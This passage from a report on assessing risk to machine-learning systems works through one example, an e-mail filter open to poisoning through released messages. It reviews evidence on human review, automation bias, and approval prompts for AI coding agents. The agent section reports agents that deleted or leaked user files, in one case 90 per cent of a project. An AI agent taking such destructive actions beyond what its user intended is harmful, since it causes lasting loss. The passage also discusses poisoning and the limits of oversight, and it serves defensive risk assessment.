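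One of the statements combines recovery within 24 hours, meeting deadlines and a success rate above 90 per cent, so a team that recovers quickly but misses deadlines has no correct answer. Another concerns the team's score in compliance audits, which an assessor could look up instead.

Fotis and colleagues appear to have one scoring instruction backwards. They mark the statement that technological failures do *not* reduce the team's performance as reverse-coded. A resilient team would strongly agree and get 1 point instead of 5. Resilience has only two statements, so a perfectly resilient team would score 3 out of 5.

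The score also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Fotis and colleagues suggest letting each organisation set its own weights, but their example covers only five dimensions and leaves out resilience. The later version of trustSense weights every dimension equally. A team that scores 1 for threat awareness and 5 for the other twelve dimensions would average (12 × 5 + 1) / 13 = 4.69, which is "very high" (4.5 or above) on the published scale. Two honest, cooperative and technically excellent engineers who never think about attackers could get that score, and AI_TAF would then lower its estimate of the poisoning risk.

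### Anonymous answers

trustSense protects respondents by collecting very little. Members of a large team all open the same link, which identifies the team but not the person. The browser calculates each person's score and sends it as a single number, and the server adds it to a running total and discards it. In teams of up to eight people, members agree on their answers in a meeting, and the manager submits them.

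A risk assessor who knows how many people have responded and watches the average can work out an individual's score, although Kioskli and colleagues write that even the assessor cannot infer an individual's answers. If nine people average 4.0 and the average falls to 3.7 after the tenth response, the tenth person scored 10 × 3.7 − 9 × 4.0 = 1. Showing the average only after everyone has answered would prevent this, though in a small team the manager hears the discussion anyway.

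Anonymity also makes the scores harder to check. An assessor who sees only a total and a count cannot distinguish a team in which everybody scored 3 from one in which half scored 1 and half scored 5, and would want to know what the second team disagrees about. Researchers would need the separate answers, which the server never receives, to test whether the statements measure the dimensions reliably. Because no account is needed, an engineer could apparently fill in the questionnaire several times to get a better score.

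### Scripted teams and one hospital

Kioskli and colleagues call trustSense empirically validated. They had experts review the questionnaire for clarity and completeness, then tested the software with scripts that simulated teams and attackers at different levels. Simulated teams with better answers got higher scores and more advanced advice. Of the 40 simulated attackers at the four lower levels, 37 ended up in the matching category.

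The scripts show that the software scores answers consistently, but not that a high score means a well-prepared team. The imaginary teams' "maturity" was only the answers that the scripts submitted, and they never had to deal with an attack.

The only test with a real organisation was at a European healthcare provider that uses AI to support diagnosis. Its technical team scored 3.9 out of 5 and its cybersecurity team 3.5. Kioskli and colleagues call 3.5 "intermediate", although it is the lowest "high" score on the scale that Fotis and colleagues published. The technical team was weakest on resilience and openness to interventions, and the cybersecurity team on motivation, apparently because of its workload. If the provider used the published scoring, the reversed statement could explain part of the technical team's low resilience score.

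Management responded with resilience workshops and mentoring between the teams. Three months later, the weak dimensions had improved by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The staff were again rating themselves, so the workshops may have made them more resilient or may have taught them which answers sounded resilient. There was also no comparison group, and dimensions chosen because they scored low tend to rise the next time, since part of a low score is usually chance. The change is also small. Motivation is measured by only one statement, so in a team of five, two people moving from "neutral" to "agree" would raise its score by 0.4.

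Kioskli and colleagues, who all work for the company that makes trustSense, acknowledge most of this, listing response bias, incomplete psychometric testing and the short follow-up as limitations. They plan trials at several sites, with measurements before and after, and want to compare the scores with incident logs. Those trials would provide much stronger evidence than more scripts would.

### Watching attackers at work

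Researchers can also measure behaviour directly, as the GAMBiT project did with attackers in a simulated business network. The researchers collected questionnaires, hourly reports, keystrokes, commands and network traffic from the same people, so that others could compare what participants said about themselves with what they did (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*).

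Each participant spent two eight-hour days trying to break in and steal data. In two of the three rounds, the researchers had planted "triggers" meant to exploit particular cognitive biases. For example, some accounts had names that suggested administrator rights they did not have. A note from an earlier intruder offered credentials, and using them was quicker but riskier than attacking methodically. The control round had no triggers.

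Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, report results for 61 attackers. Those who faced no triggers got further into the network (p = 0.0495). They also aimed 68 per cent of their commands at machines on the route to the target, compared with 50 per cent among those who faced the later set of triggers (p = 0.003). The first p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the rounds took place months apart, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Several triggers, including the misleading account names, had no clear effect when the researchers examined them separately.

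The participants had also taken a practical security test beforehand, and those who did well on it got further (p = 0.0424). This modestly supports including skill in a profile. The company could give such a test to its own engineers, but not to an unknown fraudster.

Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, make a stronger case for psychological profiles. They analysed 33 of the attackers, who had completed four short scales on reflective thinking, appetite for risk and resistance to misleading framing. All four scales predicted which techniques the attackers used. For instance, more reflective attackers did more to move between machines, relative to the time they spent scouting. Skill level and the presence of triggers did not predict their choice of techniques.

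These results are less reliable than they look. The variance in how often people used each technique was 3.64 times what the statistical model assumed. In a model of this kind, that makes the standard errors too small and the tests too lenient, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their tests more conservative. A rough correction multiplies the standard errors by the square root of 3.64, or about 1.9. None of the 12 specific links would then remain significant, but the overall tests for reflective thinking and one of the framing scales would.

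*Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025), another analysis of GAMBiT data, found that people less willing to take risks used more techniques for keeping their access to a machine. The correlation was −0.43, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.065). Even a reliable correlation would only describe an attacker's style, whereas an assessor mainly needs to know whether the attack will succeed.

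GAMBiT is more useful as an example of how to measure judgement. One of its methods was to observe what attackers did when they found an account that seemed to have administrator rights. Some checked the rights first, and others tried to use the account immediately. The company could similarly record whether its analyst opens the release log before accepting a new supplier. A good result is harder to fake on this measure than on a questionnaire. The record still needs interpretation, because an analyst who skips the check may be short of time rather than biased.

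### Differences between testers

The attackers differed greatly. Beltz and colleagues ranked progress through the network from 1 to 12, and most participants never got past 2. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, only 13 of the 33 attackers showed signs of moving from one machine to another. Stable differences between individuals accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how often people used the various techniques.

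These people attacked a network rather than an AI model, so the figures do not carry over directly to the red-team testers companies hire to find flaws in their models. But if those testers differ even half as much, the result of a test depends heavily on who does it. Suppose one tester in five would discover that hijacked mailboxes can poison the filter. A company that hired one tester would miss the flaw 80 per cent of the time, and one that hired five independent testers would still miss it 33 per cent of the time. An assessor should therefore record how many people tested the filter and what they tried, and should not treat one tester's failure to find a flaw as proof that the filter is safe.

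### What profiling costs the staff

A profile can also do harm, especially if managers use it to decide pay, promotion or blame. AI_TAF already gives engineers a reason to score themselves highly, and these uses would strengthen it. McCormac, Calic and colleagues, in their work on the reliability of the HAIS-Q, tested three extra questions meant to identify people who claim too much. Such questions may catch careless exaggeration, but probably not a team that has agreed to inflate its scores.

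Personal profiles can lead managers to blame staff, even when the answers are honest. If fraudsters poison the filter and the analyst scored low for vigilance, managers can easily attribute the attack to the analyst. They may then discipline the analyst and leave the release button connected to the training data.

Personality tests also reveal things that an employer has little reason to know. A question about resilience under stress, for example, may reveal something about a person's mental health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to any information about an identifiable worker, whether or not AI is involved. It allows a company to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and it gives extra protection to health data. Consent is usually a weak legal basis in employment, because staff cannot easily refuse their employer. A company would also struggle to argue that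 it needs a profile that does not predict how people perform.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if an employer uses it to allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. Employers must tell workers before using such a system. A questionnaire with a fixed scoring rule, such as trustSense, is probably not an AI system under the Act. The chatbot that Kioskli's group proposed in 2024 for questioning defenders probably would be, and it could be high-risk if managers used its results to decide who may retrain the filter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so a company would need to check which date applies to it.

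The law allows a company to test skills that a job requires. An exercise with planted releases is easier to justify than a personality test, because it concerns the work itself and the analyst can see why the result matters. The company should still tell staff that such exercises take place, and it should not use individual results in decisions about pay.

### A study that would settle the matter

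No study has compared people's profiles with how well they protect a machine-learning system. Researchers could recruit engineers and analysts from many companies and give them a personality test, the trustSense questions and a short practical test of how poisoning works. Everyone would answer twice, a month apart, to show how stable the scores are. The researchers would then plant fraudulent releases in batches of ordinary mail and count how many each person missed, without showing the profiles to anyone involved in the exercise.

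The number of batches matters as much as the number of people. Suppose a trait has a true correlation of 0.3 with vigilance, but luck affects results so much that those on any two batches correlate at only 0.1. With five batches per person, the observed correlation would shrink to about 0.18, and researchers would need about 240 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 30 batches, it would be about 0.26, and 110 people would be enough.

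The researchers should vary the time allowed for each batch to compare the effect of a profile with that of a deadline. They should also check whether adding the profile improves on predictions from the practical test alone. If it does not, companies can drop the profile and avoid the legal and personal problems it brings.

Finally, they should decide in advance how large a difference would justify changing a risk rating. If people with high profile scores missed 18 of 100 planted releases and people with low scores missed 20, the profile would have some predictive value, but far too little to change a risk rating by a whole level.

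## How much protection does a human operator's attention give?

Risk assessments often list human review as a control and rate the risk lower because of it. Under AI_TAF, the company with the e-mail filter could improve its vulnerability rating just by introducing the Monday check, since the rating depends on how many of the available controls the company has adopted. In Murphy and Matthews' formula, a check that scores 4 out of 5 for effectiveness cuts the risk by 80 per cent. But if the engineer misses the fake supplier two times out of three, as the SPAR-H estimate suggested for a stressed newcomer in a hurry, the check stops only a third of such attacks.

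### Why most alerts are false

Imagine a larger company with the same kind of filter and 10,000 employees, who each send in about one report a day. Ten of the 10,000 daily reports are malicious. A detector picks out suspicious reports for an analyst to check. It flags 99 per cent of the malicious reports, but also 1 per cent of the honest ones:

real alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

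share of alerts that are real = 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) = 9%

The analyst gets about 110 alerts a day, and about 100 of them are false. The detector classifies 99 per cent of all reports correctly, but honest reports outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the honest ones produces most of the alerts.

At four minutes each, the alerts take 7 hours and 20 minutes, which is most of a working day. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 91 per cent of the time and would stop no attacks. The table compares this detector with two others, assuming that the analyst always has 440 minutes a day for alerts:

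| Detector | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share real | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 99% of malicious and 1% of honest reports | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% | 4 minutes |
| Flags 90% of malicious and 0.1% of honest reports | 9.0 | 10.0 | 47% | 23 minutes |
| Flags 99.9% of malicious and 3% of honest reports | 10.0 | 299.7 | 3% | 1.4 minutes |

The detector in the second row misses one attack a day but may still protect the company better than the first. If the analyst has 23 minutes for each alert and recognises 95 per cent of the real ones, the company stops 8.6 attacks a day. To stop as many with the first detector, the analyst would have to recognise more than 86 per cent of the real alerts, with four minutes for each alert and ten times as many false ones.

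At the original company, employees release 4,000 messages a week. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, the analyst would dismiss about 2,000 false alarms a year, possibly without seeing one real attack. The fake supplier's 40 releases would roughly double the alerts in the week they arrived, but the analyst could still miss them in a list sorted by time.

Research on security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, suggests that false alarms wear analysts down. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, cite several studies in which analysts suffered from overload and alert fatigue, and time spent on false alarms made them more likely to overlook real threats. In one exception they cite, participants did not see false alarms as a primary problem and complained more about managers who cared mainly about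 metrics. An assessor can therefore treat the number of false alarms as a warning sign, but cannot use it to calculate how many attacks were missed.

A very accurate machine creates the opposite danger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The paper distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The analyst at the larger company could easily make errors of omission, because only one unflagged report in about 99,000 is malicious and checking them would almost always seem a waste of time.

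### A trial with 2,784 participants

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence of automation bias. It reports that participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), reports more mixed results.

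The participants, whom the researchers recruited online, checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions by hand, so that they could control the errors. They also varied three conditions at random:

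- Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10 per cent.

Only the last seven screens counted towards the results. Four of them had wrong suggestions, so someone who accepted every suggestion would score 43 per cent and someone who rejected them all would score 57 per cent. The participants scored 66 to 68 per cent.

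Bengio and colleagues report that participants who had to enter a value accepted more of the wrong suggestions but rejected fewer of the right ones. The extra work made them more reluctant to object. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent against 66), but the two groups were equally accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between participants.

That reluctance would still matter for the e-mail filter, because accepting a fraudulent release does far more harm than rejecting an honest one. If an engineer has to write a justification for every rejected release but can approve the rest with one click, the form encourages the more harmful error. The company could instead require a short reason for approving a new sender.

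Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a clear effect. The result for the suggestions fits poorly with a statement by Bengio and colleagues that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour, though three suggestions may be too few to form a lasting impression.

People with a more sceptical view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes a week earlier, but only for 1,230 of the participants. This correlation does not show that making staff more sceptical would make them more accurate.

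The type of error mattered far more than any of the conditions. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors they could detect only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

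The fake supplier resembles this last type. Each message looks like an ordinary invoice, so the engineer can recognise the attack only by remembering how releases train the filter. An exercise with clumsy, badly spelled fakes would therefore overestimate the protection the Monday check gives.

The trial had no group that worked without suggestions and no group that was told the suggestions came from a person, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes came from trusting a machine and how many from the difficulty of the task.

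### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared advice from a machine with advice from a person. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The public sample came from nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

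Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

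In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about twice as high, at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. An assessor estimating how often people follow bad advice should use the higher figures.

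Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they interpret this as distrust of algorithms. But they count anyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice, which seems to include people whose answer was already right. If so, the figures are weak evidence of distrust.

The cadets' advantage is probably real, but its cause is unclear. They had studied AI and military decision-making, and they were better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds compared with 52 per cent for the public. The surveys took place three years apart, and many people gained experience with AI in that time. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores and AI background but cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from the effect of differences in the kind of person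 who goes there.

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of trials against 4.6), but this made little difference to the public. This suggests that it is worth telling staff how well a tool has performed, at least if they have the training to use the information. Participants also followed human analysts almost as often as the AI, so at least some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague's opinion. This is another reason to hide the first engineer's verdict from the second.

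### Experts doing their own work

Most people in these experiments had no personal stake in the answers. Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that help people analyse data and looked at why their findings on automation bias disagreed. By their count, nine studies found it and four did not.

Five of the studies that found bias used crowd workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as asking medical students to label articles. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

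These counts are approximate, since the list of nine includes one study twice and the breakdown adds up to ten. Ziadeh and Knoche also do not combine effect sizes, and a small study of experts can easily miss a moderate bias. Many of the crowd-worker studies also used harder tasks, because they asked for predictions rather than judgements about the present. The pattern is still plausible, because crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, while doctors have to deal with the consequences of accepting a wrong diagnosis.

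Security staff are more like the doctors, so the results for crowd workers probably exaggerate how readily an analyst would accept one bad recommendation. But the experiments left out some of what makes the analyst's job difficult. About half the suggestions in the two trials above were wrong, which regularly reminded participants to be careful, whereas the analyst may go a year without seeing an attack. The fraudsters also choose messages that look normal and can wait for a busy week.

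An assessor can therefore rely on the direction of some effects, but not on the percentages. Expertise helps, errors are harder to catch when spotting them requires an understanding of the rules, and extra work discourages people from objecting. Ziadeh and Knoche also cite studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately if they formed an opinion before seeing its recommendation. The company could test this with little effort by showing the engineer the list of new senders before the filter's verdicts.

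### Security practitioners on language models

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations about the risk. They spoke to seven analysts, nine engineers, three red-team testers and six managers. All had used large language models, and most worked in Western Europe.

Each participant drew an ideal workflow that included a language model, then rated the likelihood and impact of five risks: invented or inaccurate output, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks, and over-reliance on the model. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews. Participants mostly blamed it on human factors, including inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine contributes to the decision. A few admitted they did not always check a model's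 output.

One manager described how this happens gradually. Staff find that the model works, skip a review because that is easier, and then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody consciously chose to give it. This would be hard to detect in a risk assessment because the written procedure would still require a review.

With older tools, security staff had worried mainly about false alarms. Now they worried more that a model would classify a real attack as harmless and nobody would notice.

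Most participants therefore wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. The third detector in the table above shows why this makes sense only if somebody has time to check the alerts. Compared with the first, it flags one more attack about every 11 days, but it also produces 200 more false alarms every day and cuts the time for each alert from 4 minutes to 1.4. If the analyst recognised 90 per cent of the real alerts with the first detector and 80 per cent with the third, the company would miss almost one more attack a day.

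Participants thought that language models helped beginners most, but some said that only experts could reliably spot the models' errors. Explanations from the model may not solve this because, as one engineer pointed out, they can be persuasive even when the conclusion is wrong.

These interviews record opinions, so they cannot show how often over-reliance leads to a missed attack. The researchers also put over-reliance on the list themselves, although participants had raised related worries earlier in the interviews. The study is better evidence of a gap between the safeguards people recommend and the ones they use. For example, many participants advised running models on the organisation's own computers to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services at work. An assessor should therefore ask for records of actual reviews rather than rely on a manager's description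 of the procedure.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent makes the reviewer's job harder because it acts as well as advises. Coding agents, for example, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of such agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so.

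Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval for its actions. In 31, the request for approval gave the user too little information to judge it. The two counts add up to 111, so six reports involved both problems.

Zhong and colleagues explain that users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. Strict settings can also lead users to turn off protections. One user switched off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

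Paying more attention would hardly help with the uninformative requests. A typical request shows the command the agent will run if approved, but not which files the command will change. A user who carefully reads a request to run a set-up script still does not know what the script contains.

The 105 reports do not give a failure rate for human review. People rarely publish accounts of requests they read and refused, so nobody knows how many accidents review prevented. Where the report made it clear, 83 per cent of users noticed the damage at once, but 40 per cent of the losses were permanent. The 83 per cent is probably too high, since people cannot report damage they never discover. Even so, many users were attentive enough to notice the damage but had no chance to prevent it.

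*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen ask users to approve actions as they come up, 16 let users limit what the agent can access, and 14 let users write rules for it. All 21 use at least one of these methods. This shows only what developers chose to build, though Wang and colleagues regard it as large-scale validation of human involvement. Developers might have chosen approval requests because these work, or because they are easy to add and shift responsibility to the user.

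Wang and colleagues say that approval requests provide a strong security guarantee, but also that a single programming task can trigger dozens of them and that users become "OK-button machines". The guarantee depends on how carefully users read the requests. Users can also avoid the requests by clicking "always allow", but this gives the agent wider permissions, and the systems offer no principled way to narrow them again.

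If the two engineers at the e-mail company used a coding agent to maintain the filter, it might ask for approval 60 times during one update. Suppose one of those requests would give an outside service access to the training data. An engineer who properly reads one request in five, chosen at random, has a 20 per cent chance of catching it. If the agent asked only before changing access rights or training data, it might make three requests, and the engineer could read them all.

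As a further change, Zhong and colleagues propose that users review results instead of commands. Their system holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them, and asks in advance only about actions that nobody can undo, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less often, and the agents succeeded as often as before. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area for the user to judge. These results do not show how often a real user would then spot the problem, but the user would at least see which files had changed.

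Long periods of supervision may also weaken the skills that supervision requires. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply a 1983 argument known as the irony of automation, which holds that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice at the work itself. Their position paper does not test these remedies. There is some evidence of such skill loss in medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became worse at finding tumours unaided within three months of getting AI support.

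### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for a possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

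Awareness is a modest standard, because a developer could try to meet it with a warning and a training module, without measuring how many errors the reviewers catch. The experiments above give little reason to think a warning would be enough. Beck's participants had the rules in front of them and still missed most of the errors that depended on those rules.

The EU AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment adopted this year, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the duties are unchanged. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen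 Problem*, criticises the amendment for postponing demands on high-risk systems that she considers excessive, rather than fixing them.

An ordinary e-mail filter is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover this company's filter even after 2027. An assessor can still use the article's list as a minimum. For example, if the analyst cannot stop an update, the assessment should not count the analyst's attention as protection against it.

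### How an assessor should credit human review

A review stops an attack only if the fraudulent item reaches the reviewer, the reviewer recognises it, and somebody acts before it does harm. The assessor can estimate each part separately:

protection = share that reaches the reviewer × share the reviewer recognises × share stopped in time

The planted-release exercise measures the middle term. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea, "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether staff depend too much on an AI system. Suppose the company plants 20 separate fake-supplier campaigns over a year and the engineer catches 16, or 80 per cent. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. Even if the engineer caught all 20, the lower limit would be 83 per cent.

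A cautious assessor would use the lower limit, 0.56. If 90 per cent of releases pass through the check, and the engineer can always block a suspicious one in time, the protection is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1, or about 50 per cent. An attack that would succeed 60 per cent of the time without the check would then succeed about 30 per cent of the time with it. This might justify lowering the vulnerability rating from 4 to 3, but hardly to 1.

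The exercise has to resemble real work. If the company planted ten campaigns every day, the engineer would see far more fraud than usual and probably stay more alert than in an ordinary week. Some tests should fall in busy weeks, and the company should repeat the exercise after it changes the screen, the staff or the number of alerts.

Before running such an exercise, the assessor can look at the records. If an engineer has approved thousands of releases in two seconds each, the check deserves no credit. A record with no rejections is harder to interpret, since there may have been nothing to reject. Automatic approval also deserves no credit, even if the policy describes it as human oversight.

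If the engineer sees only the releases that a detector has flagged, the assessor should not treat the two as independent checks, because the engineer cannot catch anything the detector misses. If the detector flags 90 per cent of attacks and the engineer recognises 80 per cent of those, together they stop 72 per cent of attacks and 28 per cent get through. Treating them as independent would give an estimate of 98 per cent stopped and only 2 per cent getting through.

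Until the company has its own results, the assessor should calculate the risk twice, once without the review and once with a guess at its effect. If the risk is acceptable only in the second calculation, the company should test the review before relying on it, or adopt the safe default for new senders. That default protects the filter when a reviewer skips the check, but not when the reviewer approves every request without reading it.

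## Do structured and automated assessments estimate risk better?

An exercise with planted releases replaces the assessor's guess about one check with a measurement, but most of the other ratings for the e-mail filter are still opinions. A company could try to replace these too, using a fixed questionnaire, a database of known attacks or a language model. Murphy and Matthews' 64 factors partly do this, and newer tools calculate the whole ranking automatically.

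A structured or automated tool gives the same result for the same answers, however tired or optimistic the assessor is. But its makers chose its questions, formulas and data, so it may only replace the assessor's bias with theirs and spread that bias to every company that uses the tool.

### How FRAME calculates a risk

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a tool for owners who know their own system well but are not experts on attacks. It works in five steps:

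1. The owner describes the system, chooses one threat actor and answers 33 questions. Eleven concern the damage an attack could do, 18 concern conditions that make attacks easier or harder, and four concern the type of model, task, data and field. ChatGPT first rewords the questions to suit the system.
2. A ready-made map links each attack to the conditions it needs and the damage it can cause. The researchers built the map from the literature and refined it with experts. It has dozens of entries, because it lists variants of the same attack separately.
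3. A database supplies success rates from published papers.
4. The program gives each attack a score from 0 to 10 and ranks the attacks.
5. ChatGPT writes a scenario for each of the top five.

The calculation starts with feasibility. Score(f) is the owner's answer about condition f, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 suits the attacker best. For an attack a:

F(a) = product of Score(f) over all the conditions that a needs

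The program then takes logarithms and rescales the results:

N(a) = (log(F(a) + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among all the attacks. If SR(a) is the published success rate and I(a) is the impact, the likelihood L and the final score S are:

L(a) = N(a) × SR(a)

S(a) = 10 × L(a) × I(a), up to a maximum of 10

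Some attacks also work physically, for example through a sticker on a road sign. For these, the program calculates a separate physical likelihood and combines it with the digital one as 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical). It also sets some attacks' scores to zero, for example when an attack needs the model's confidence scores but the system reveals only its decisions.

The published formula for impact contains an error. It multiplies 1 − Score(i) over every kind of damage i, so damage with the maximum score of 1 would reduce the risk to zero. Shapira and colleagues write that the impact rises with the number and severity of the kinds of damage, so they presumably meant 1 minus that product.

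FRAME also multiplies ordinal answers such as "easy" and "very easy". *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a paper on ordinary software flaws, calls this kind of arithmetic invalid.

Because of the rescaling, the most feasible attack always gets N = 1, even on a very well protected system. If the company made every attack half as feasible, the scores would hardly change. The scores can therefore rank attacks on one system, but they cannot show that the system has become safer. Shapira and colleagues suggest assessing an organisation's models separately and merging the results into one list, but a minor risk to a well-protected model could then rank above a serious risk to an exposed one.

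### The e-mail filter's score depends on the threat actor

Suppose the company turns its five-point answers into 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. According to the map, a digital evasion attack by someone who sees only the filter's decisions needs four conditions, while targeted poisoning needs about eight. The owner answers 0.8 for every condition except how easily the threat actor can alter the training data and how easily they can influence its labels.

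The impact is 0.4 for evasion and 0.8 for poisoning, consistent with the earlier ratings of 2 and 4. The success rates of 75 per cent for evasion and 60 per cent for poisoning are invented. Evasion is the most feasible attack, with F = 0.41, and the least feasible has F = 0.01.

| Threat actor | F for poisoning | N for poisoning | Poisoning score | Evasion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only send mail (0.2 for both questions) | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
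| The same outsider, with the two questions counted as one | 0.052 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Fraudster who already controls mailboxes (0.8 for both questions) | 0.168 | 0.76 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The first two rows differ because an employee who releases a message adds it to the training data and labels it in a single click. An outsider only has to hijack a mailbox, but the formula counts that obstacle twice.

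The choice of threat actor matters even more. An engineer who thinks of attackers as outsiders without a login would get a poisoning score of almost zero from the questionnaire, and that score would look precise even though it was based on a misunderstanding.

ChatGPT's rewording can also influence the answers. For a system that scores product reviews, it told the owner in a note on the physical attacks question that such attacks typically do not apply, and pointed them towards "Not Possible". That was sensible advice for text reviews, but a similar hint on the question about training data could leave a real risk out of the assessment, because a single zero removes every attack that needs that condition.

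Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on a real e-mail security system that looks for phishing, fraud and spam. The threat actor was an outsider who could send messages and see whether they arrived. One kind of evasion ranked first, with a score of 7.48, and the rest of the top five were two other kinds of evasion and two attacks on privacy.

Poisoning was not among them, although one of ChatGPT's scenarios mentions that retraining might use e-mails the attacker had sent. The owners' answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system resists poisoning or whether the attack ranked low because it depends on so many conditions.

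### Success rates from published papers

The researchers built the database by searching Google Scholar for papers published since 2010 and keeping those from well-known conferences and journals. They used ChatGPT-4o to extract the type of attack, the system and the success rate, then checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the publications and cybersecurity for 21 per cent.

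Researchers have little reason to publish an attack that failed. Suppose they try ten attacks on spam filters, and four work 90 per cent of the time while six work 10 per cent of the time. If they publish only the first four, the database shows a success rate of 90 per cent, but the average for all ten is 42 per cent. Leaving out failed attacks would not affect the ranking if it inflated the success rates of every type of attack equally, but nobody has checked whether it does.

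The database also leaves out much of what criminals do, such as the cropped and blurred phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues found, which were too simple to be a research contribution. A success rate measures only how often an attack works when someone tries it. FRAME has no equivalent of the assessor's threat rating, so an attack that happens daily can score the same as one that nobody has attempted.

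The success rates may also be less specific to each system than Shapira and colleagues intended. The same evasion attack scored 7.48 against both the e-mail system and a model that ranks product images. It scored 5.984, exactly 80 per cent of that, against two systems that score text on shopping websites. All four results fit a single success rate of 74.8 per cent, with an impact of 1 for the first two systems and 0.8 for the others. If that is the explanation, the database used the same success rate for fooling an e-mail scanner as for fooling an image ranker.

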